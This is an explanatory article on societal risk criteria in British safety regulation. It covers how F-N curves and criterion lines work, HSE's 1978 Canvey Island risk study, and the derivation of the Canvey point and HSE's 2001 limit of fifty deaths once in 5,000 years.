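# Societal risk criteria for accidents killing many people in UK safety regulation

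## How frequency–number curves describe accidents that kill many people

Societal risk criteria are limits on the estimated frequency of accidents that kill many people. British safety regulators use them alongside limits on the risk to each individual. The best-known criterion from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most workplace risk in Great Britain, applies to accidents that kill fifty or more people. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites, has a target for accidents that would kill a hundred or more. Engineers and inspectors have applied such criteria mainly to chemical works, nuclear stations and railways. They usually work from an F-N curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

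### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills one particular person. An analyst picks someone, usually hypothetical, who lives at a given distance from a plant or follows a given pattern of life, and adds up the chances of every accident that could kill that person. The result depends heavily on who is chosen. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a booklet for the general public, gives the example of hang-gliding, for which a national average risk of one in twenty million would be meaningless because almost nobody counted in the average ever goes hang-gliding.

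Individual risk is the right number for someone deciding whether to live near a plant, but it does not depend on how many other people live there. If one of two identical chemical plants has a single farmhouse half a mile away and the other has a housing estate at the same distance, everyone in the farmhouse and on the estate runs the same individual risk. A regulator who looked only at that figure would treat the plants alike, although the same release of gas would kill a family at one and hundreds of people at the other. Lewis (2007) makes this point with a similar pair of sites in *Risk Criteria*, a paper from the consultancy Risktec.

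Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. HSE at first had a wider measure in mind, because major accidents also cost money (for the emergency response, the lost plant and the abandoned land) and disrupt political life. In principle, an analyst could price all these harms, multiply each cost by its probability, and compare the total with the benefits of the activity. In the 1992 revision, HSE concluded that there were no agreed accounting conventions for doing this. It settled for the chance per year of an accident that kills about a given number of people, and asked decision-makers to bear the other harms in mind. Deaths therefore stand in for all the harm of a disaster, and an accident that forced everyone out of a district but killed nobody would not appear on the scale.

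HSE uses a separate term, "societal concern", for public alarm. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), societal concerns are those raised by hazards, such as genetically modified organisms, that could provoke a political response and damage trust in the institutions responsible for protecting people if they went wrong. Societal risk is the part of societal concern that arises from many deaths in a single event, and an analyst can estimate it from engineering data and a population map without measuring public opinion. Societal concern can also be high for other reasons. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, a level HSE would normally regard as trivial. HSE stepped up enforcement anyway, and its reason had little to do with the size of any single accident: people were angry about landlords who skipped cheap safety checks.

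### The three regions and the ALARP duty

British regulators fit both kinds of risk into one framework. It originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988, and in 2001 it extended the approach to the other work hazards it regulates.

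The framework has three regions. Regulators rule out an activity whose risk is in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional circumstances. People treat broadly acceptable risks as trivial in daily life, and regulators do not usually press for further reductions. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with a risk there for the sake of a benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly and keeps trying to reduce it. "Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable" here, because people still expect the risk to be managed.

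For individual risk, HSE put numbers on the boundaries in 2001:

- A worker's risk of death becomes unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year.
- For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- The boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable is 1 in a million a year, for workers and public alike.

HSE described these limits as guidelines to be applied with common sense. The upper limits are loose, and HSE remarked that they "rarely bite". Lewis calculates that a person would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year to reach a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The fatality rate for British construction workers in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438.

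In practice, regulation therefore relies mostly on a legal duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test deliberately favours safety, so an employer cannot refuse a measure merely because it costs somewhat more than the benefit is worth. HSE also expects more of operators when the risk is higher. Just below the limit of tolerability, they must make a considerable effort for even a marginal gain, while near the bottom of the tolerable region further spending may not be worthwhile.

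In 2001 HSE explained that the upper limit on risk and the ALARP duty have different moral foundations. The limit is based on equity, since everyone has a claim to some minimum of protection, however profitable a nearby plant may be. ALARP is closer to a comparison of costs and benefits. HSE combined them because cost-benefit analysis alone sets no ceiling on the risk to a few people, and with only a ceiling, operators would have no reason to improve once below it. In all three regions HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice, whatever their risk estimates.

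The government is now reconsidering parts of this framework. A taskforce on nuclear regulation reported to the prime minister in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the taskforce wanted the government, not individual regulators, to define the national standard for the tolerability of risk. One of its 47 recommendations concerns the gross-disproportion test, and Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expected the effects to reach well beyond the nuclear industry. Ministers accepted all 47 in March 2026 (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). But at the end of September, Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment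 Principles, which its inspectors use to judge nuclear plants, and planned to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026).

### Where the frequencies come from

Most plants close without ever having had an accident that kills three hundred people, so a regulator cannot learn from experience how often a particular plant will have one. The frequencies have to come from analysis, which operators present in a safety case. This document identifies the hazards of a site, describes the measures that control them, and argues that those measures are enough. Operators of the more dangerous kinds of site must submit one to the regulator. A nuclear operator must satisfy inspectors with its safety case before it can build, and again at important steps in construction, commissioning and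 operation.

The numerical part of a nuclear safety case is a probabilistic safety analysis, which other industries usually call quantified risk assessment. Analysts first list "initiating events", the things that could go wrong, such as a pump failure or a burst pipe. They then draw a branching tree for each event, showing what might happen next depending on which safety systems work. A single reactor design has many thousands of paths through these trees. Analysts assign a frequency to each initiating event and a probability to each later failure, using the records of similar equipment where they exist and engineering judgement where they do not. They multiply these figures along each path to get its frequency.

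HSE's booklet gives a simplified example in which the main pumps feeding water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, but the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. The two failures together have a frequency of 1/100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year, which the assessor would accept as remote. The assessor next considers a milder sequence in which the reactor shuts down but the emergency pumps fail to remove the leftover heat. If that is too likely, the designers must add a second set of emergency pumps. A power cut could stop both sets at once, so the assessor may ask for one set to run on electricity and the other on steam.

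The power cut matters because multiplication is valid only when failures are independent, and a shared cause can make the true frequency far higher than the product. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that General Electric once put the odds of one of its reactors failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. One consultant estimated about one failure in 1,000 demands, allowing for common causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

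In 1992 HSE warned readers not to take a risk figure like 1 in a million literally, because no analyst can be certain of having thought of everything. For safety-critical computer software, it would not accept a claimed failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands, since nobody can test a program on every combination of inputs. The analysis is still valuable as a systematic search for weak points. Comparing two designs, or a plant before and after a modification, is also more reliable than using the absolute number, because many of the same errors affect both estimates.

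To turn the frequency of a release into a frequency of deaths, analysts must also work out how much gas or radioactivity would escape, where the wind would carry it, how many people live in its path, and whether they would be indoors. At a coastal site, the wind may well blow the whole cloud out to sea. One leak can therefore produce several entries in the final list, from no deaths to hundreds, each with its own frequency. Analysts draw the F-N curve from this list of frequencies and death tolls.

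### Building the curve

F(N) is the total yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. An analyst calculates it by adding the frequencies of every accident on the list whose death toll is at least N. The definition uses "N or more" because a regulator can limit the frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people, for example, while the frequency of accidents that kill exactly 57 is close to nil and of little practical interest.

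Take an invented site, the "example site", with three possible accidents.

| Deaths | Frequency | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in 10,000 a year | 0.005 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.006 |
| 300 | 2 in 100,000 a year | 0.006 |

All three accidents kill at least 10 people, so F(10) = 0.0005 + 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.00062 a year, or about once in 1,600 years. Only the accidents with 60 and 300 deaths kill 50 or more, so F(50) = 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.00012 a year, or about once in 8,300 years. Only the accident with 300 deaths kills 100 or more, so F(100) = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years.

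Plotted against N, these values form a staircase that descends to the right. The value is 0.00062 for N from 1 to 10, 0.00012 from 11 to 60, 0.00002 from 61 to 300, and zero above 300. A real site has hundreds of entries, so its staircase looks like a smooth curve. Analysts use logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the number by ten, because both quantities range so widely. On ordinary axes, the frequency of the largest accidents would be too close to zero to read.

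HSE plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, but some papers plot accidents that kill *more than* N. The difference is large when the list of accidents is short. If the example site's curve used "more than N", its value at 10 deaths would be 0.00012, about a fifth of the figure above.

The same list gives the expected deaths, the average number of deaths per year over a very long run. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths and adding up gives 0.005 + 0.006 + 0.006 = 0.017 a year for the example site, or one death every 59 years on average. There is a second route to this figure, straight from the curve:

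F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … = expected deaths per year

This is because adding up F(N) over every N counts each accident's frequency once for each person it kills, which is the same as multiplying its frequency by its deaths. The 60-death accident kills at least 1 person, at least 2, and so on up to at least 60, so its frequency is included in all sixty terms from F(1) to F(60). For the example site, the sum has ten terms of 0.00062, fifty of 0.00012 and 240 of 0.00002, which gives 0.0062 + 0.0060 + 0.0048 = 0.017, as before.

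TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, states that expected deaths equal the area under the curve. This holds only on linear axes. On a logarithmic graph, the stretch from 1 death to 10 is wider than the stretch from 61 to 300, although the first contains only ten terms of the sum that gives expected deaths and the second contains 240. A reader therefore can't reliably judge expected deaths from such a graph by eye.

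An operator needs the expected number of deaths for an ALARP calculation. Lewis gives about £6 million per life saved as the typical figure in the British offshore industry in 2007. The example site would cause 0.51 deaths on average over thirty years, so by that figure a measure that removed the whole risk would be reasonably practicable up to a cost of about £3 million. This limit would be the same for a site that killed people one at a time, in 17 separate accidents every thousand years. The two sites have very different F-N curves, since the second has F(1) = 0.017 and F(2) = 0. A regulator who wants to treat them differently needs the curve, or at least a point on it.

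Individual risk would not distinguish them either. If 20,000 people lived within reach of the example site and the risk were spread evenly, 0.017 deaths a year would give each person a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million a year, below HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. People near the fence would face a higher risk than average, and an assessor would look at them first. The average resident could reasonably ignore the site, but the town as a whole would face a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of losing 300 people in a day.

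### Criterion lines and their slopes

An F-N curve only describes a hazard. To judge it, a regulator can draw a criterion line on the same graph, which the curve should not cross. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives the usual form as C(N) = L/N^α, where C(N) is the highest frequency allowed for accidents killing N or more people, L is the line's value at one death, and α sets how quickly the allowed frequency falls as deaths rise. On logarithmic axes, the line is straight, with a slope of −α.

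If the line has a slope of −1, the allowed frequency falls to one tenth when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A line that allows an accident killing 10 or more people once in 1,000 years therefore allows one killing 100 or more once in 10,000 years, and one killing 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. If the slope is −2, the allowed frequency falls to one hundredth for the same tenfold rise. Starting from the same point, the line allows an accident killing 100 or more people once in 100,000 years, and one killing 1,000 or more once in 10 million years.

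The choice can determine whether a site passes. The example site's curve is level along each step while both lines fall, so the curve is highest relative to the lines at the step's right-hand end. Checking the curve at 10, 60 and 300 deaths is therefore enough.

| Deaths (N) | Example site, F(N) | Limit, slope −1 | Limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00062 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.00012 | 0.00017 | 0.000028 |
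| 300 | 0.00002 | 0.000033 | 0.0000011 |

The site is below the shallower line everywhere, with its narrowest margin at 60 deaths. Against the steeper line, it is within the limit at 10 deaths but reaches about four times the limit at 60 and 18 times the limit at 300. The results differ only because of the choice of line. Lewis treats any slope steeper than −1 as a deliberate aversion to accidents with many deaths, though analysts dispute whether −1 is neutral.

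A line also needs a height, which depends on what the line covers. Lewis imagines a company that could not survive an accident killing 10 or more people more often than once in 10 years, or one killing 100 or more people more often than once in 300 years. A line through those two points has a slope of about −1.5. If the company runs 30 similar plants and divides the allowance equally, the limit for each plant is once in 300 years for 10 or more deaths and once in 9,000 years for 100 or more. A limit that sounds strict for one site may be lax for a whole industry, and vice versa. Some regulators draw two lines. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and the ALARP duty applies in between. The upper lines that Lewis collected from regulators around the world differed by a factor of more than 100.

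### Farmer's curve and the Reactor Safety Study

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, introduced the idea of limiting accidents by frequency and size together. In 1967 he drew a limit on a graph of accident probability against the amount of radioactive iodine released. As Wellock recounts, Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, and bent the curve to hold large releases to a lower risk. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986), in *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk*, showed that the line is a probability density, which concerns accidents of about a given size. It is therefore not strictly an F-N criterion line, since F(N) adds up all accidents of that size or larger. Curves of cumulative frequency against deaths reached a wide audience with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed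 by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen's team plotted the predicted early deaths from accidents at 100 reactors beside those from fires, dam failures, air crashes and earthquakes, and found that the other hazards were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. They put the uncertainty in their nuclear probabilities at a factor of five either way. Critics attacked the comparisons, the data and some of the calculations, and in 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its support. The study's reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident that year, because it had identified some of the weaknesses that led to the accident. Rasmussen's team drew no criterion line on their graphs, and wrote that a broader segment of society should judge what level of risk was acceptable.

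## Canvey Island: estimating the risk of mass casualties from a cluster of sites

Three years after the *Reactor Safety Study*, HSE published a similar assessment of the oil refineries, gas stores and chemical works clustered on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, and along the shore of neighbouring Thurrock. On publication day, 20 June 1978, the employment secretary, Albert Booth, told MPs in a written answer that the assessment was the first inquiry of its kind in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978).

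### The sites and the planning dispute

About 33,000 people lived on Canvey Island. British Gas ran a terminal there for liquefied natural gas imported from Algeria. Texaco and London and Coastal Oil Wharves ran tank farms for flammable liquids. The mainland to the west had several oil refineries, a factory that bottled liquefied petroleum gas (propane and butane), ammonia plants and an ammonium nitrate fertiliser works. The whole cluster lay within a strip nine miles long and at most two and a half miles wide.

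The main tanks in the area could hold about 106,000 tonnes of natural gas, 29,000 tonnes of propane and butane, and 16,000 tonnes of ammonia, according to a list a minister gave in Hansard that July. Natural gas is liquid only when very cold, and propane and butane only when cold or under pressure. If a tank broke open, the liquid would boil off into a cloud, which could drift towards houses before igniting. Ammonia, and hydrogen fluoride from the refineries, could poison people without any fire. The only two roads off the island met at a single roundabout, downwind of the Thurrock plants.

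Two companies, Occidental and United Refineries, had permission to build new refineries on the island. Occidental started work in 1972 and stopped the next year for a design review, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering reference work. United Refineries had not started. Residents opposed both refineries, and in July 1974 their MP, Sir Bernard Braine, held up Commons business overnight with what he called the longest backbench speech for over a century. A few weeks earlier, an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough had killed 28 people. Barrell, in *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, a paper from HSE's major hazards unit, writes that Flixborough did more than any other event to create the political will to control such plants.

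The environment secretary, Anthony Crosland, set up a public inquiry into whether to revoke United Refineries' permission. It sat in February and March 1975, and the inspector recommended revoking it. One of the inspector's technical assessors suggested a study of all the risks in the area together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one site would set off an accident at another. Ministers deferred their decision and asked for the study.

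HSE was responsible for the study but gave most of the work to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. About 30 engineers, chemists and other specialists took part at various stages. They began in April 1976 and expected to finish by the end of the year, but took until April 1978. Braine put the cost at £400,000.

### How the team estimated the risks

The investigators first visited each site to find out what went on there, what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. They asked the same questions about the ships, road tankers, trains and pipelines that carried dangerous substances through the area. HSE reported, in a passage that Braine read to the Commons, that none of the companies had systematically examined the few serious events that might hurt people outside their sites. The team concluded that the main risks were large releases of ammonia,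 hydrogen fluoride, liquefied natural gas, liquefied petroleum gas and flammable liquids.

They also had to consider chains of accidents, such as an exploding tank throwing metal fragments through the wall of another, because their terms of reference covered "major interactions" between installations. Some of these chains were too complicated to resolve in the time available. HSE left three pieces of work for the companies, which a minister listed in Hansard. Two were to find out how likely a fragment from a process explosion was to pierce a spherical ammonia tank at Fisons, the fertiliser maker, and how likely a railway accident was near the tank. The third was to analyse how the ammonia plants at Fisons and Shell would isolate a leak, and to review their emergency plans.

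Next the team needed a frequency for each accident. Lees (1982), in *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, contrasts their approach with that of Rasmussen's team, who had no disastrous meltdowns to count and so had to calculate a frequency from equipment failures. Pressure vessels had burst, pipelines had broken and trains had crashed, though usually without the worst consequences. The Canvey team could therefore use the historical record directly and needed hardly any fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures.

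Historical records are a weaker guide when they contain few accidents. If a type of tank has never ruptured, an analyst can still work out an upper bound on its rupture rate from the number of years such tanks have been in service. With 1,000 tank-years and no ruptures, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000 a year. The real rate might be a hundred times lower, but the record is too short to show it. Analysts also had to judge whether a rate from other sites applied to Canvey. In December 1984, more than six years after the Canvey report, Barrell still described failure data as "scarce and unreliable".

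Lees describes the standard method analysts of the period used to estimate the consequences of a release. They calculated the heat from a fire, the pressure from an explosion or the concentration of a toxic gas at various distances, then used a second formula to convert each of these into the proportion of exposed people who would die. Lees thought the models were weakest on how a gas mixes with air in the first moments of a release, how heavy gases spread over uneven ground, and how much escape and shelter would help. HSE admitted similar gaps. In January 1979, Braine asked for the scientific justification for a safety zone of only one kilometre around the methane terminal. According to Hansard, a minister replied on HSE's behalf that scientific knowledge of how vapours disperse was limited.

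### The estimates

The team estimated individual and societal risk, first for the plants as they found them and then assuming the operators carried out a list of improvements. *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*, by Dunster, HSE's deputy director general, gives typical figures from the report.

| | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual risk of death, per million a year** | | |
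| Existing plants | 530 (1 in 1,900) | 130 (1 in 7,700) |
| Existing and proposed plants | 920 (1 in 1,100) | 140 (1 in 7,100) |
| **Accidents killing more than 1,500 people, per million years** | | |
| Existing plants | 1,700 (once in 590 years) | 300 (once in 3,300 years) |
| Existing and proposed plants | 2,910 (once in 340 years) | 400 (once in 2,500 years) |

At the rate first estimated for the existing plants, an accident killing more than 1,500 people had about a 5% chance of happening within thirty years. Accidents of that size alone would account for at least 2.5 expected deaths a year (1,500 × 0.0017). The improvements would reduce the thirty-year chance to just under 1%, but individual risk would still have exceeded the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year that HSE adopted for members of the public in 2001.

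HSE attributed about a third of the risk from existing installations to the British Gas terminal, and expected that share to stay about the same after the improvements.

### The improvements

Most of the measures were simple. HSE wanted British Gas to empty a pipeline that carried liquefied petroleum gas from the terminal and take it out of service. It wanted Texaco and London and Coastal Oil Wharves to enlarge the containment walls around their tanks to keep burning liquid out of the streets. The investigators also suggested water sprays to dilute any escape of hydrogen fluoride, and a new tanker road on the western side of the island. They urged the Port of London Authority to make sure every ship in the estuary kept to the eight-knot speed limit. If Occidental built its refinery, it would need a water spray around the unit that used hydrogen fluoride, and HSE also wanted a new pipeline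 for moving liquefied petroleum gas to and from ships.

HSE believed it could enforce all of this under the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. A company could choose another method if it could show that the result was equally safe. HSE also expressed "serious doubts" about whether British Gas should go on storing such large quantities at the terminal, but did not tell it to stop.

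British Gas agreed to empty the pipeline. By March 1981 it was also closing its in-ground tanks, which had provided about three-quarters of the area's natural gas storage capacity. Between the report's publication and October 1981, HSE served three enforcement notices on one of the high-risk installations and began one prosecution, according to Hansard (1981). Braine had told the Commons in March that the methane terminal had received three notices for neglecting elementary precautions.

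### What HSE was prepared to tolerate

HSE concluded that the risk it had first found was too high and had to be reduced. Booth told Parliament that, provided the operators carried out HSE's recommendations, there were "no health and safety reasons why the existing installations should not continue to operate". The same applied to three outstanding refinery proposals. HSE also said that its findings should not cause fear on the island, since the most likely outcome was that nothing at the plants would ever hurt anyone outside them.

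Nobody in HSE or the government gave a figure separating risks that had to be reduced from those that could remain. Dunster confirmed that HSE had proposed no numerical criteria for accepting risks and mostly decided case by case. He thought some risks were too high in any circumstances. Below that level, acceptability depended on the activity's benefits and on how hard it would be to reduce the risk further, and "no risk which is easily reducible can be described as acceptable". He therefore thought no general acceptable level was possible, because the same risk might be cheap to reduce at one plant and very expensive at another. Barrell also thought there could be no single target, because acceptability was so much a matter of judgement.

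This is the ALARP duty without a number for the upper limit, and it explains why HSE objected to a risk of 530 in a million but not to one of 130 in a million. The higher figure included risks that the operators could remove at reasonable cost by adding walls and sprays and emptying a pipeline. After that, HSE saw no further reduction in risk that would justify closing a plant.

HSE's nuclear inspectors were working to much lower figures. In 1979 they published levels of risk below which they would not normally search in detail for improvements. For accidents, these corresponded to between 0.5 and 5 fatal cancers per million people a year, at least 26 times lower than the improved figure for Canvey. Dunster stressed that these levels were not limits. He attributed the difference to a widely shared sense of what was proper, which made the policy "expedient but not necessarily right".

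The case for the new refineries was that they would add little risk if the companies built them to HSE's specification and everyone else made the improvements. Individual risk would then rise only from 130 to 140 in a million, and residents would still be far safer than before. Without improvements, the refineries would have raised it from 530 to 920. The argument is weaker for societal risk, because even with all the improvements the new plants would raise the frequency of accidents killing more than 1,500 people by a third, from 300 to 400 per million years.

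### Objections from residents and engineers

On 26 June 1978 Braine chaired a public meeting between the team that wrote the report and about a thousand local people. He told the prime minister afterwards that the team had "totally failed" to convince the audience about the refineries. In the Commons on 3 August, according to Hansard, he welcomed the proposed improvements but called the conclusion on new refineries "lunatic". HSE had compared the future risk with the present one and found a large reduction. Braine's constituents thought the present risk should never have existed, and that a reduction they were entitled to should not be used to justify new hazards. Both sides accepted that the improvements would help, so the estimates could not settle the disagreement.

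Braine also objected to averaging. He said HSE's summary figure was that people in the area were three times more at risk than elsewhere in the country, but families next to the methane terminal might face ten times the risk. Guy Barnett, the junior environment minister, replied that the team had assessed specific districts, including five on Canvey Island that were fairly close to its installations. Braine asked again for a separate assessment of the people living next to the terminal, but Barnett did not commit to one.

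Evacuation was a harder problem for HSE. Braine pointed out that clearing the island would take several hours, and that HSE's advice for most of the disasters it described was to stay indoors and shut the windows. He asked who would have time to give that advice as a gas cloud approached. Barnett said that HSE would talk to the local authorities about emergency planning and the value of another road, and that the investigators were not experts on roads.

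The report's appendices also skipped number 10. The missing document was a British Gas paper on the dangers of liquefied natural gas. According to Braine, the company's experts believed that the gas could not explode in the open air. HSE explained that it had decided the paper was not appropriate for the final version, but too late for the printers to renumber the other appendices. Hansard shows that a minister then arranged for a copy to go to the Commons library. Braine suspected that vested interests had put pressure on the authors, but he offered no direct evidence. Lees saw a more general problem, which was that HSE tended to end up making industry's case because companies were reluctant to defend their own plants in public.

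Engineers complained instead that the estimated risks looked too high. Lees noted a wide gap between the casualties such studies predicted and those past accidents had caused, and saw some reason to suspect that the estimates were pessimistic. HSE's spokesmen did not quite agree on whether any pessimism was deliberate. Dunster wrote that the team had been as realistic as possible but that its estimates were almost certain to include some pessimism. Barnett told the Commons that HSE had asked the team to err on the side of pessimism throughout. The effects of cautious assumptions multiply, so four assumptions that each double the estimate make it sixteen times too high.

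Dunster replied that it would be difficult to argue that either the probabilities or the numbers of casualties had been overestimated by more than a factor of ten. If the frequencies were ten times too high, the existing plants would be expected to cause an accident killing more than 1,500 people once in 5,900 years, rather than once in 590. If the casualties were ten times too high, the accident expected once in 590 years would kill more than 150. HSE maintained that the original situation needed improvement even allowing for some overestimation.

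### The reopened inquiry and the second report

In the summer of 1978, Occidental decided for commercial reasons not to go ahead with its refinery for the time being. In 1980, ministers reopened the inquiry into United Refineries' permission so that objectors could respond to HSE's findings. Michael Heseltine, the environment secretary, reported the result to the Commons in March 1981. The inspector had no real disagreement with HSE about the size of the risks, and agreed that the refinery would add comparatively little to them. But the inspector thought the methane terminal should not stay so close to people's homes unless British Gas could install a "foolproof device" to protect them. Heseltine ordered a full inquiry into the terminal and again put off the decision on the refinery.

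Lees regarded this kind of objection as the most fundamental. Improving the models can address doubts about an estimate, but not the objection of someone who accepts the estimate and still believes that any chance of such a disaster is too much.

HSE commissioned further work in response to criticism of its methods and of the size of the risks. Its second Canvey report, published in 1981, used revised methods and gave rather lower estimates. According to HSE, a government advisory committee later used that report to set a "just tolerable" point for accidents in ports of 500 deaths once in 5,000 years.

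## The Health and Safety Executive's reference point of fifty deaths

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances made Canvey a national benchmark. It advised the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, and in 1991 it published a study of the risks of transporting dangerous goods around Great Britain. Ten years later HSE proposed a limit for major industrial sites, also citing Canvey as the precedent. Both limits use a frequency of once in 5,000 years, but the committee's was for 500 deaths and HSE's was for 50.

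### The 1991 study of dangerous goods in transit

The committee wanted to know whether the existing traffic in dangerous goods put communities at intolerable risk, and what could be improved. Its study covered chlorine, ammonia, liquefied petroleum gas, petrol and explosives carried by road and rail. It also covered ports that handled bulk quantities of dangerous substances other than explosives.

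Explosives needed the most elaborate analysis. In forty years, accidents with explosives in transit had killed only one person in Britain, a firefighter, so the team could not work out from the record alone how often a load might kill ten or thirty people. *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (Williamson, 1992), by HSE's chief inspector of explosives, describes their method. The team sorted explosives into seven groups by how easily they went off and what happened when they did, and reduced the road loads to eleven typical sizes. For the types that can detonate all at once, they used records of twelve V2 rocket attacks in the Second World War to work out how far the lethal effects would reach.

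They then divided a representative road route into 28 sections by the number of people on the road or living beside it, and assumed that all the country's explosives traffic passed through each section in turn. Combining the eleven loads with the 28 sections gave 308 pairs of frequency and deaths, enough to draw an F-N curve for the whole country. Most of the risk on the roads fell on other road users.

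The committee judged that none of the risks it studied were intolerable and few were negligible. It concluded that the national risks from explosives needed reducing. Its suggestions included better protection of loads from tyre fires and ending the use of nitroglycerine-based blasting explosives.

### Lines through the Canvey point

The committee needed criterion lines to reach these verdicts. To set them, it looked for a place where the authorities had already decided that a risk of this kind could continue. According to HSE's summary in the 1992 edition of its tolerability booklet, the committee started from the second Canvey report. From that report it derived an upper limit of 500 deaths once in 5,000 years for the risk to any local community. Williamson calls this limit the "Canvey point".

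The committee gave the line a slope of −1, making no special adjustment for aversion to large accidents. Some people had asked whether explosives in particular called for one. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a review for the European Maritime Safety Agency, gives the upper line as F = 0.1/N. At 500 deaths this is 0.0002 a year, or one in 5,000, so the line passes through the Canvey point. It allows accidents killing ten or more people once in 100 years, and accidents killing 1,000 or more once in 10,000 years.

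The committee drew a second line a thousand times lower, at F = 0.0001/N, and treated anything below it as negligible. Spouge and Skjong report that the committee put a monetary value on the deaths such a risk would cause and found it too small to justify the cost of even a cursory risk study and a short committee discussion. The calculation can be reconstructed for a hazard that follows the lower line up to accidents with 1,000 deaths, which would cause about 0.00075 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death, the value the committee used for safety measures, preventing all of them would be worth about £1,500 a year.

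The ALARP duty applied between the two lines, but for ports the committee added a "scrutiny level" that depended on how much trade a port handled. It reasoned that Canvey's risk had come with a large volume of trade, and that a small port with the same risk would handle much less trade in return. The committee therefore divided Canvey's tolerable risk by its tonnage and multiplied the result by each port's tonnage. In Spouge and Skjong's version, the scrutiny line is 0.000000032/N for each tonne handled in a year, so a port handling 300,000 tonnes a year has a line at about 0.01/N, a tenth of the Canvey limit. If a port's risk was above its scrutiny line, the committee asked whether the trade was worth the risk at all. If it was below, the committee asked only whether particular safety measures were worth their cost. The scrutiny line for a port busier than Canvey would be above the intolerable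 line, so only the intolerable line mattered.

The committee scaled the same figure up to the tonnage of the whole country to get a national scrutiny level. It could not decide whether this level, or any other, marked an intolerable national risk. The local limit kept any one community from facing a greater danger than Canvey's residents had, but the national total was spread over many communities, and the committee had no national equivalent of Canvey to compare it with.

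Roads and railways were less like the original case, because the people at risk are spread along a route rather than living around a cluster of tanks. The committee nevertheless tested each major route, and the national trade in each substance, against the undivided Canvey line. HSE conceded that some of the comparisons with national totals had "rather tenuous links" to the benchmark. It defended this "reading across" on the grounds that the hazards were similar and that the Canvey work had already withstood extensive scrutiny, including public inquiries and debate among ministers and in Parliament.

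For a time, the lines were also used outside dangerous goods. London Underground adopted them for its passengers in the 1990s, with a national scrutiny line of 6/N, sixty times higher than the local limit. It dropped them in about 1999 in favour of HSE's limits on individual risk. After the Piper Alpha disaster, HSE proposed that the refuge on an oil platform, where the crew would shelter from a fire or explosion, should fail less than once in 1,000 years, and it plotted this proposal on the committee's graph. If a failure killed all 100 people on board, the proposal would lie exactly on the 1991 line, although HSE warned against reading too much into the comparison.

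### The 2001 proposal

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE proposed a single point rather than a line. The risk of an accident causing "the death of 50 people or more in a ..." would be intolerable "if the frequency is estimated to be more than one in five thousand" a year. In F-N curve notation, F(50) must not exceed 0.0002 a year.

The proposal applies to "a single major industrial activity", which HSE defines as one whose risk is assessed as a whole. Its examples are all the chemical manufacturing and storage units that one company controls at one location, a pipeline across the country, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE was thinking particularly of cases where there is some choice about whether to accept the hazard, such as whether a chemical works beside a housing estate should keep operating. It warned that the figure might not be valid for very different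 dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a football crowd.

The figure does not apply to proposals for new homes near an existing plant either. For these, HSE starts from individual risk and in most cases advises against any significant housing development where a resident's risk would be more than 10 in a million a year. That is a tenth of the limit for members of the public already living with a hazard. HSE is stricter about new housing because refusing permission costs little compared with altering a plant that is already running.

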